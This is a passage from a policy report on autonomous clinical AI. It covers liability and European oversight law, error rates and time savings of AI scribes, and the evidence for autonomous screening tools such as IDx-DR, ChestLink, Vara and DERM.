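Critics object that such rules can make clinicians take the blame for what they could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The first row of the table is the most common example. If a hospital gives a radiologist two minutes per scan and software that is usually right, the radiologist will predictably miss some of the software's errors. In the mammogram experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, about four in five ratings by inexperienced readers were wrong too. Under the rule, those readers would be liable for mistakes that most of their peers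 would also have made.

The patient could also lose a negligence claim. Courts usually judge negligence by what a reasonably competent colleague would have done, so a doctor who trusted the software may not have been negligent if most competent colleagues would have trusted it too. A developer who described the product as assistive could still argue that the doctor was responsible.

Clinicians should arguably keep some liability, because they choose when to use the software, may have information about the patient that the software lacks, and have more reason to check its output if they can be sued. The argument for developer liability is that developers control the training and testing and can spread the cost of injuries across all their customers. Asking whether the clinician had the time, information and skill to catch the error would be a fairer test than relying on the product's label.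 It would also be slower, because a court would have to examine how the hospital had organised the work.

European law is shifting some of the liability to manufacturers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

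### What American providers asked for

The same dispute surfaced in October 2026, when comments closed on FDA's discussion paper about generative AI devices. Vaidya reports that provider groups want developers to answer for these devices because the groups consider developers best equipped to evaluate their own tools. A small clinic can't test a language model on thousands of cases and would not notice if an update made it slightly worse.

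*AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' main lobby group, filed its recommendations on the last day for comments. Ten months earlier, in December 2025, the association had urged FDA to set standards for how vendors and developers measure their devices after hospitals start using them (American Hospital Association, 2025). It named bias, invented output and "model drift", a change in performance over time, as problems that existing rules do not fully cover.

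The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants clinician oversight to be central to the design of the rules. Its emphasis differs from the providers', though the two positions need not conflict. A regulator that relies more on clinicians to catch errors may require less from developers before a product goes on sale.

Providers are right that a hospital cannot supervise a system it cannot inspect, though they also have an obvious interest in moving costs to developers. Developers have the same problem when they build devices on another company's general language model, as they often do. The law firm Katten notes that monitoring may have to cover that underlying model as well as the developer's own. If the underlying model's owner changes it and a device starts giving worse advice, the doctor and the developer may not know why.

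The FDA can require a manufacturer to test and monitor a device, but it does not decide who compensates an injured patient. Making developers responsible for performance would therefore not, by itself, protect a doctor from a malpractice suit, though it would produce evidence that a court could use, such as a record of how often users catch the device's errors.

### Legal duties of human oversight

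European law goes further and requires human involvement in some decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 could apply to a system that refused a patient a place on a treatment programme.

The GDPR restricts autonomous clinical AI but does not ban it, because the right has exceptions. For decisions that use health data, the main exceptions are the patient's explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest. Even then, the organisation has to safeguard the patient's rights, which normally includes letting the patient contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

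Whether these rules apply depends largely on how the word "solely" is interpreted. European data protection authorities say that token human involvement does not count, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a risk score that doctors almost always follow might count as an automated decision even if a doctor signs every order. A system labelled as assistive could then face the rules for autonomous ones.

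Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

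High-risk systems include medical device software that needs an outside body's assessment before it goes on sale. The Act's rules for these products were due to start on 2 August 2027, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. For some uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, the start date is 2 December 2027.

Knowing the risk of deferring to wrong advice helps little if people still do it. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a hospital could appoint a trained overseer with the power to stop the system and still not know whether that person catches one error in five or four in five.

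## Record-keeping

Record-keeping seems to be one of the safest uses of AI with a high degree of autonomy. Writing a clinical note does not act directly on the patient, a doctor can correct the note the next day, and a clinician has to sign it. Writing notes without AI also takes doctors a lot of time. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, an overview of AI documentation, they spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour of direct patient care, often working one or two hours into the evening.

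The UK National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) left out administrative systems because they are "not so directly linked to patient care". Companies seem to reason the same way. A doctoral student in biomedical data science said in one of the 20 interviews for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) that many startups build agents for billing and getting insurers' approval because mistakes there do little harm.

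In terms of the harm formula, this argument depends on clinicians catching most errors in notes and on the rest rarely hurting anyone. Both assumptions are open to question.

### From speech to signed note

*Ambient AI Tools*, a teaching page, describes how an ambient scribe works. A microphone, often in a smartphone, records the consultation. Speech recognition software turns the recording into text, and another program labels each remark as the clinician's, the patient's or someone else's. A language model writes a structured note from the labelled transcript, and the clinician edits and signs it.

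Errors can enter at every step. If the software mislabels a speaker, a relative's illness may end up in the patient's history. The language model may leave out something important or add something nobody said. It also cannot see the physical examination, so the doctor has to describe the findings aloud.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes. In one consultation, a doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. In another, the patient still had to arrange a heart tracing, but the note recorded it as already done. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite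 allergy to aspirin.

### Signing without reading

An AI scribe is assistive as long as a clinician reads the draft before signing it. On Ye and colleagues' scale for medical language models, it would be at L1 because it summarises information without making recommendations. But if the doctor signs without reading the draft, the note reaches other staff unreviewed, and the scribe is autonomous. The software, the hospital's policy and the signature a pharmacist sees on the note are the same in both cases.

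Hospitals often can't tell whether physicians read AI-drafted notes before signing them. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), about 70% of physicians use an AI scribe, but no technical check confirms that they have read the notes, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine there, doubts that anyone who has just read 49 perfect notes will give the 50th their full attention.

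The number of edits is a poor substitute for such a check. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports on a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. Of 960 notes with editing data, the physicians left 14.9% unchanged. Some physicians changed about 2% of the words on average, and one changed 69%. But a physician may have read an unedited note and found it correct. In a separate sample from the pilot, physicians had no safety concerns about 68% of the drafts.

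### Time and burnout

Two randomised trials published in 2025 tested whether AI scribes save time and reduce burnout. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Time spent on each note fell by 9.5% more with Nabla than in the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX made no significant difference.

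Nabla saved little time in absolute terms. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that time per note fell by 41 seconds, compared with 18 seconds in the control group. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the average probably understates the saving in those visits. Burnout scores improved by about 7% relative to the control group with either product, a result the researchers want larger trials to confirm. Physicians said clinically significant inaccuracies appeared "occasionally" and reported one mild adverse event.

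At the University of Wisconsin, 66 practitioners began using an AI scribe called Abridge at different times, in random order. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfilment hardly changed. The trial slides, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), report that the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%.

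The Wisconsin practitioners spent about 22 minutes less a day on notes. The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health reports a 30-minute reduction, which matches the trial's estimate for after-hours work. That estimate was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations.

Larger but non-randomised studies point to similar savings. A 2026 study in JAMA compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe with 6,772 who did not. According to Medical Economics, adopters saved 16 minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that savings this modest are unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout. Doctors may feel better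 because they can look at the patient instead of the screen, or because a scribe makes documentation less tiring even when it takes just as long.

Estimates of time saved tend to be higher in simulations and surveys. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took 36.3% of a simulated visit without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians believed they were saving hours a week outside clinic, but the record system logged 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour a week. Human scribes may save more time than the software. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study of two emergency departments in which human scribes cut documentation time by 36%.

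Doctors therefore do benefit, but less than early reports suggested. These trials were not designed to test whether patients fare better or worse. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, call safety the "outstanding and urgent unanswered question" and ask for studies comparing clinical outcomes when doctors use AI scribes with outcomes when they take notes in other ways.

### How many notes contain errors

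In the Davis pilot, physicians checked 356 drafts of their own visits and rated the risk each error would pose if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with an error rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented information | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
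| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

One draft recorded an anxiety drug for the patient when the spouse was the one taking it, an error the physician rated 2. A false statement that the patient had diabetes was rated 4, and a false instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, was rated 5. At least one error rated 4 or 5 appeared in 5.3% of the drafts. At that rate, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts would have needed correction to prevent a risk of serious harm. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rate may be higher.

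Fox and colleagues used AI models to look for errors in 565 notes from their three scribes. The models proposed 13,678 possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute the 5,898 most important ones, and 618 survived. These affected 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no access to patient records, which would normally supply a name and date of birth. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%.

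Two clinicians checked samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33. However, they also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be genuine, so the models' standard was probably strict. When Fox and colleagues gave one of the models a more lenient instruction, it accepted 79.0% of a sample of possible errors instead of 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

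Omissions are especially hard to catch because, as *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out, a doctor can delete a false sentence on reading it but has to remember the conversation to notice a missing one. The paper cites a clinician review of nearly 13,000 sentences that found omissions at a rate of 3.45% and inventions at 1.47%. Automatic checking does not yet solve the problem. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models do little better than chance at spotting what a note leaves out. The Wisconsin trial used a language model to score its notes, so their average thoroughness score of 4.57 out of 5 is weak evidence that little was missing.

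Doctors' own notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which reviewers found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In a study led by the Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and several clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and raters scored the notes without knowing which were AI-written. The AI notes scored lower on every aspect of quality, according to The Hospitalist. For a patient with back pain, the AI notes averaged 20.3 out of 50 and the human notes 43.8. Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult, with accents, background noise and masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The AI notes were also unedited drafts, so the study is a good test of what would enter the record without a doctor's review, but not of how AI scribes perform with one.

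### Replies to patients

Hospitals also use language models to draft replies to patients' online portal messages. After the clinician sends a reply, the patient may be the only person who reads it, and may act on it within minutes.

The time savings are doubtful here too. Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied 162 clinicians at Stanford, who used about 20% of the available drafts. The clinicians reported less work exhaustion but did not reply faster. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians in San Diego spent more time reading messages and sent longer replies when a draft was available.

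Chen and colleagues (2024) asked six cancer doctors to assess GPT-4's draft answers to questions from simulated patients. In 7.1% of the assessments, the doctor thought sending the draft unedited could cause severe harm, and in 0.6% that it could cause death. Most of the dangerous drafts failed to convey how urgently the patient needed care.

Biro and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring how often doctors catch AI errors. They gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with 18 AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one dealt with all four. The doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. The test was small, and doctors might take more care with patients they know.

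### How a false entry spreads

A note stays in the record after the visit, and other people use it. Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) examined more than 100 million notes from one American health system and found that about half of the text duplicated earlier notes about the same patient. A false diagnosis that a doctor copies into later notes can look better supported each time it appears, although every copy has the same source.

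The false aspirin allergy shows how this could hurt someone. Doctors normally give aspirin at once for a suspected heart attack, but a doctor who sees the allergy in an old note may withhold it. If somebody has also added it to the structured allergy list, the prescribing software, which can't detect that the patient's answer was inaudible, will warn against aspirin every time a doctor tries to order it.

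Other AI systems may also read the note. One note in the audit by Fox and colleagues listed a temperature the patient had taken at home as a clinic measurement, with the impossible value of 13.7°C. A program that calculates sepsis risk might reject that number, but it would probably accept a wrong value that looked plausible. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on medical AI agents that rarely invented information when tested alone. When the agents worked in sequence, the rate of invented information approached 14%, because early errors led later agents to make things up.

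In 2025 Fortune reported a case from London in which an AI-generated summary wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes and suspected heart disease. He found out when he was invited to diabetic eye screening. The health service said that a member of staff had noticed the errors but saved the original version by mistake, so the errors entered his record despite human review. The patient was not physically harmed.

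The head of a healthcare AI startup told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues in an interview that if AI wrote patients' histories straight into permanent records with no human oversight, there would be "terrible mistakes" once the numbers were large enough. This is a prediction, but rare errors do add up across many notes. The University of Wisconsin's health system had produced 208,447 notes with its scribe by early 2026. If one signed note in 10,000 contained an error as dangerous as the aspirin allergy, its records would contain about 21 such errors, and most of its doctors would never have seen one.

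Anyone's ability to correct a record is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because only the doctor and the patient know what was said, and the doctor's memory of it fades within days. A pharmacist may question an odd dose but has no reason to doubt an ordinary one. A hospital could reduce the risk by making doctors confirm each allergy, drug and dose separately, while letting them skim the rest of the note. Wachter points to a design that marks each draft green or yellow, where yellow means that the software could not identify a word or found a contradiction. This would show doctors which drafts need a closer read, provided that the software can detect when its output is a guess.

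### Which documents drive care

"Documentation" covers several products, and some of them influence treatment much more directly than others.

| Document | Who acts on it | Likely result of an error | What a checker can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | Insurer | Wrong payment | The signed note |
| Transcript | Clinician or note-writing software | Misheard drug or symptom | The recording, if the hospital keeps it |
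| Visit note | Other clinicians, now and later | Wrong drug, missed test | The doctor's memory of the visit |
| Summary of the record | Clinician about to treat the patient | A decision based on a missing or false fact | The original records, if there is time |
| Discharge letter | Family doctor, pharmacist and patient | Drug stopped, repeated or given at the wrong dose | The hospital record, which the reader may not be able to see |

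Billing is the strongest candidate for autonomy. In the Wisconsin trial, professional coders compared the billing diagnoses with the notes and scored visits with the scribe 6.87 out of 10 on average, and those without it 5.94. Mistakes mainly cost money, and insurers have their own reasons to look for them. The costs can still be large. Another 2026 study found that doctors with scribes each brought in about $3,044 more a year. Claim denials did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but higher bills may reflect more complete notes, extra work or exaggeration. A billing code can also affect care if a later doctor takes it for a confirmed diagnosis.

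Discharge letters allow less autonomy, because the family doctor who receives one was not in the hospital and may change the patient's drugs the same day. AI could still improve these letters, since tired hospital doctors often write incomplete ones. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that drafts written from electronic records reduced safety risks compared with doctors' own summaries. Clinicians approved those drafts, so the result supports assistive use. A hospital would need separate evidence to send the letters unread.

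A professor of medicine interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues thought that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit allows a correction, but not in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. The same scribe's notes could therefore need only a light check in a clinic for routine blood pressure reviews but a careful one in an emergency department.

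### When a scribe becomes a medical device

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro write that scribes have "largely sidestepped regulatory requirements". In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software from the definition of a medical device. It also excludes software that keeps patient records, as long as it is not meant to interpret them for diagnosis or treatment. A scribe that only drafts a note of what people said can usually claim to fall outside the FDA's rules. One that suggests a diagnosis or a drug may not be able to, depending partly on whether the doctor can independently check the basis for the suggestion.

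Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, makes a similar distinction. It does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it only turns a conversation into a record, but does if it proposes a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician has not mentioned. England is stricter. NHS England's 2025 guidance says a tool using generative AI to summarise a consultation probably counts as a medical device, and asks for registration in at least Class I, the lowest class, in which manufacturers generally declare for themselves that they meet the requirements.

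Some rules apply to the clinician rather than the product. Since September 2025, a Texas law has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review all the records it generates and to tell patients about its use. Medical Economics reports that some lawyers read the law as covering any note written with AI.

These regulators look mainly at a product's intended use, so a scribe that records a nonexistent aspirin allergy can remain outside device rules even though the error could be as harmful as bad advice. Whether those rules apply can also change when vendors add functions. If an update lets a scribe suggest tests or prepare prescriptions from the conversation, the hospital has a different product under the same name, and its earlier checks of note quality provide little evidence about whether those suggestions are safe.

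## Diagnosis and screening without a doctor's reading

In April 2018 the retinal screening software IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. Screening has several features that make autonomy easier to test and limit, even though a missed disease can blind or kill, while most errors in a clinical note do no harm.

The software answers one narrow question, and staff take the images in a standard way. Experts with better equipment can usually establish the right answer, so the developer can measure the error rate before anyone relies on the product. If the software finds disease or cannot read the images, the patient goes to a doctor, who examines them before starting treatment. The doctor therefore catches false alarms, though they still take time and cause worry, while an all-clear takes effect without review.

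### From photograph to referral

IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore, runs in ordinary primary care clinics. The operators in its main trial had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe how it works:

1. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
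2. Within seconds, an algorithm checks that the photographs show the right area and have adequate focus, colour and exposure.
3. If they fail, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator gives eye drops to widen the pupils and may try three more times.
4. Separate detectors search good photographs for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their outputs.
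5. The system reports that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, that it has not, or that the images are too poor.

Patients who test positive need to see an eye specialist. Those who test negative need another check in a year, the interval American ophthalmologists recommend for people with no or mild retinopathy.

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American clinics in 2017. Certified photographers also took wider, three-dimensional photographs of every patient's retinas and scanned the retinas for swelling. Expert readers then graded the images. The researchers had both an expert grading and a software result for 819 patients.

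| Expert grading | Software detected disease | Software did not |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy (198) | 173 | 25 |
| None or mild (621) | 65 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected) of 87.2% and a specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) of 90.7%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. In the trial, the experts judged better photographs than the software did, whereas in the laboratory they had judged the same ones. IDx funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

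The images were usable for 96.1% of patients. Of the 33 patients whose images were too poor, ten had more than mild retinopathy, so a clinic that assumed patients with unreadable images were probably fine would have missed those ten cases. Another 40 patients had no complete expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

The 25 missed cases matter because a negative result means waiting a year for the next check, while ophthalmologists recommend that people with more than mild retinopathy return sooner or see a specialist at once. However, the software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Conventional screening also misses many cases, since fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, and ophthalmologists using an ophthalmoscope detected between 33% and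 73% of cases in earlier studies.

Such a narrow test can leave other eye diseases undetected, however. The software did not flag six of 11 people with a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. It was not designed to find either disease, but a patient may take "not detected" to mean that their eyes are healthy.

### What use has added

The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The manufacturer also accepts liability for the system by contract, which the paper calls exceptional.

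The best evidence of benefit concerns access. In ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, everyone offered autonomous screening completed an eye examination, as *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes. Only 22% of the control group, who received a referral to an eye specialist, did so. But 36% of those with an abnormal AI result did not go on to see a specialist, so referral is a safe default only if patients can and do attend.

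Developers have repeated this study design with other equipment. When the makers of IDx-DR moved to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye and covers less of the retina, they ran a new study at eight clinics, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. A rival product, AEYE-DS, has been tested in three studies with more than 1,200 patients in total, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026).

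### Signing off only the normal X-rays

IDx-DR gives a result to every patient with usable photographs. Doing the same for chest X-rays would be much harder because they can show dozens of abnormalities. Software can instead score how suspicious each X-ray looks and report only those below a threshold, leaving radiologists to read the rest.

ChestLink, which the Lithuanian company Oxipit launched in Europe in 2022, works this way. Oxipit first runs it on a hospital's old X-rays to estimate how many it could clear. The company claims that ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting and that its sensitivity is 99.9%.

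An independent evaluation was slightly less favourable. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran ChestLink on the X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals and compared its results with the judgement of three chest radiologists. ChestLink missed ten of 1,100 abnormal X-rays (a sensitivity of 99.1%) and one of 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' original reports had a sensitivity of only 72.3% for abnormal X-rays and 93.5% for critical ones, although radiologists may leave old or trivial findings out of a report.

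ChestLink cleared 28% of the normal X-rays, but the cleared X-rays made up only 7.8% of the total, because most of these hospital patients had something wrong. Oxipit's higher estimate could still be right elsewhere. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a clinic in Kaunas uses ChestLink for check-ups of employees and drivers. A much larger share of those X-rays is probably normal.

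A larger British evaluation covered 82,761 X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* reports that ChestLink cleared 26.5% of the X-rays that clinicians had called normal. It also cleared 426 X-rays in which clinicians had reported an abnormality, and 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant. Because the clinicians' reports were the standard, an abnormality that both they and the software missed would not have counted as an error.

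British hospitals cannot yet use ChestLink autonomously. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain that UK radiation rules require a human to sign the report. They add that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, and that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal.

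### What a stricter threshold costs

Plesner's group later tested a different product at several thresholds. The results, from *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), show how quickly the returns diminish. The last column is calculated from the sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Normal X-rays cleared, of 730 | Abnormal X-rays missed, of 1,231 |
|---|---|---|
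| 99.9% | 179 | About 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 | About 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 | About 25 |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more normal X-rays and misses about 11 more abnormal ones. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only 41 more and misses about 13 more.

The number of misses is also a poor measure of their severity. When the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, it missed critical findings in 2.2% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports. In AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, Plesner suggests that radiologists do better on serious findings because they consider the patient's clinical situation.

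### Vara and breast screening

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% are normal. On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced European certification for software that can report a clearly normal mammogram with no radiologist reading it. The certificate covers only organised screening. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the software does not clear.

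The main published evidence is *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a German study of 461,818 women. Some of its authors work for Vara. The software tagged 56.7% of the mammograms as normal, but radiologists found 45 of the study's 2,881 cancers among them. The software also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they had judged a mammogram normal but it had rated the image highly suspicious. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

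Radiologists could still read every mammogram in this study. As The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out, the study tested AI-supported double reading, not the mode that Vara has now had certified. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal, cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. The programme would also have called back 15% fewer women for further tests than without AI.

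The gain in detection comes from the safety net, which a programme could use while radiologists still read every mammogram. Autonomy saves radiologists' time but means that a few more cancers are missed.

Those 45 cancers are also a minimum, because they include only the ones that radiologists found. Radiologists found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 mammograms tagged normal when neither of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and 1.3 when at least one did. Automation bias could explain the difference, since a radiologist who sees a "normal" tag may look less carefully. But radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the AI viewer, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

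### Ten thousand screens

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. The numbers below of mammograms cleared and cancers missed are illustrative. The time saved is based on two readings of 39 seconds each, the average for mammograms tagged normal in the German study.

| Threshold | Mammograms cleared | Radiologists' time saved | Cancers among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
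| Very strict | 3,000 | 65 hours | 0 |
| Strict | 6,000 | 130 hours | 1 |
| Loose | 8,000 | 173 hours | 4 |
| Very loose | 9,000 | 195 hours | 10 |

Moving from the very strict threshold to the strict one saves 65 hours but results in one more missed cancer. Moving from the loose threshold to the very loose one saves 22 hours but results in six more. A programme with enough radiologists might reject even the first change, but one with a backlog of several months might accept it, because late readings also delay diagnoses.

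The harm is somewhat smaller than the last column shows. Cancers with low scores tend to be faint, so radiologists would have missed some of them too. If they would have found half of the ten, five more cancers are missed with the very loose threshold than with radiologists reading every scan.

A threshold that suits one population may not suit another. The strict setting misses one cancer in 60. In a clinic for women with breast lumps, where 600 in 10,000 might have cancer, the same sensitivity would mean ten missed cancers per 10,000 women. Restricting the certificate to organised screening is therefore a safety measure.

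### Skin lesions in the British health service

In England, software alone can now discharge some patients from the urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and a program called DERM classifies it. If the result is benign, the patient leaves the pathway with advice to keep watching the lesion and seek help if it changes. If DERM flags a possible cancer or precancerous growth, a dermatologist reviews the case.

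NICE, which advises the health service on treatments and devices, allowed this for three years while the manufacturer, Skin Analytics, gathers more evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) calls for regular monitoring and for a clinician to review the results of all patients with black or brown skin, so DERM is autonomous for some patients and assistive for others in the same clinic. In the company's recent data, DERM has not missed a cancer in patients with black or brown skin, but the numbers are small. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible for DERM, such as those under hair, on the palms or soles, or near a nail.

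NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients should give informed consent. It also advises new sites to consider having a clinician do a second read at first, and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how they run the system. In October 2026, the NHS's South East region began what Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026) describes as the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history.

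In the company's NHS data, DERM detected 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* reported that DERM's sensitivity at a hospital in north-west England was 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists. DERM also raised more false alarms, with 46.5% of its positive results correct, compared with 62.1% of the dermatologists'.

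NICE's figures also give a rough idea of what the second read achieves. About 60 in 1,000 urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. With a sensitivity of 95%, DERM would miss three of these cancers. NICE's assessors estimate that a clinician's review would raise sensitivity to about 98%, leaving about one missed. But at two hospital trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges. At that rate, if DERM discharged 300 of the 1,000 patients, reviewers would keep 120 to 150 of them on the urgent pathway to find about two more cancers. These figures come from different studies, so the true ratio could be quite different, but this estimate shows why health services are tempted to drop the review.

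### When nobody looks again

The main objection to all these systems is that false negatives go unnoticed. A doctor sees the patients who are flagged and finds nothing wrong with those flagged by mistake, but patients who are wrongly cleared go home, and the clinic records their screening as a success.

Some studies count missed cancers in a way that hides them. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports a "service sensitivity" of 100% for DERM, because no patient it had discharged had returned to the same service and been diagnosed with cancer. That is encouraging, but it leaves out missed cancers in patients who went elsewhere or had not yet noticed a change. Follow-up also affects the count in breast screening. Among the studies reviewed in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, those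 that counted only cancers found at screening reported cancer in 0.64% to 0.71% of women. Those that also counted cancers diagnosed in the following one or two years reported 0.71% to 1.22%. Eisemann and colleagues will not have data on those later cancers until two to three years after screening.

The objection is weaker where screening repeats. A person with diabetes should have another eye check in a year, which gives the clinic a second, though late, chance to find disease that the first one missed. However, the same software may repeat its mistake until the disease becomes more obvious. A patient who has a chest X-ray has no repeat scheduled, and a melanoma can spread within months, so advice to return matters more in these cases.

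Performance can also change after approval, when a clinic buys a new scanner or a programme invites younger women. Vara has built a monitoring system that tracks equipment, recall rates and cancer detection at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if these measures move outside set limits. This should catch large faults quickly. If the software suddenly cleared 75% of a site's mammograms instead of the usual 60%, the change would show within days.

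A small rise in missed cancers is much harder to see. At the strict threshold in the example, a site finds at most 59 cancers a year, and chance alone would often move that number by seven or eight. If the software began to miss three cancers a year instead of one, the change in the detection rate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images, because the usual audits compare two readers' reports and can't work when nobody reads the images. But a 5% sample would cover 300 of the 6,000 cleared mammograms and would have only a 5% chance of including the one missed cancer. Programmes would have to pool samples from many sites, which could hide a fault at one of them, or match cleared patients against cancer registries and wait for any missed cancers to be recorded.

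## Prescribing and adjusting drugs

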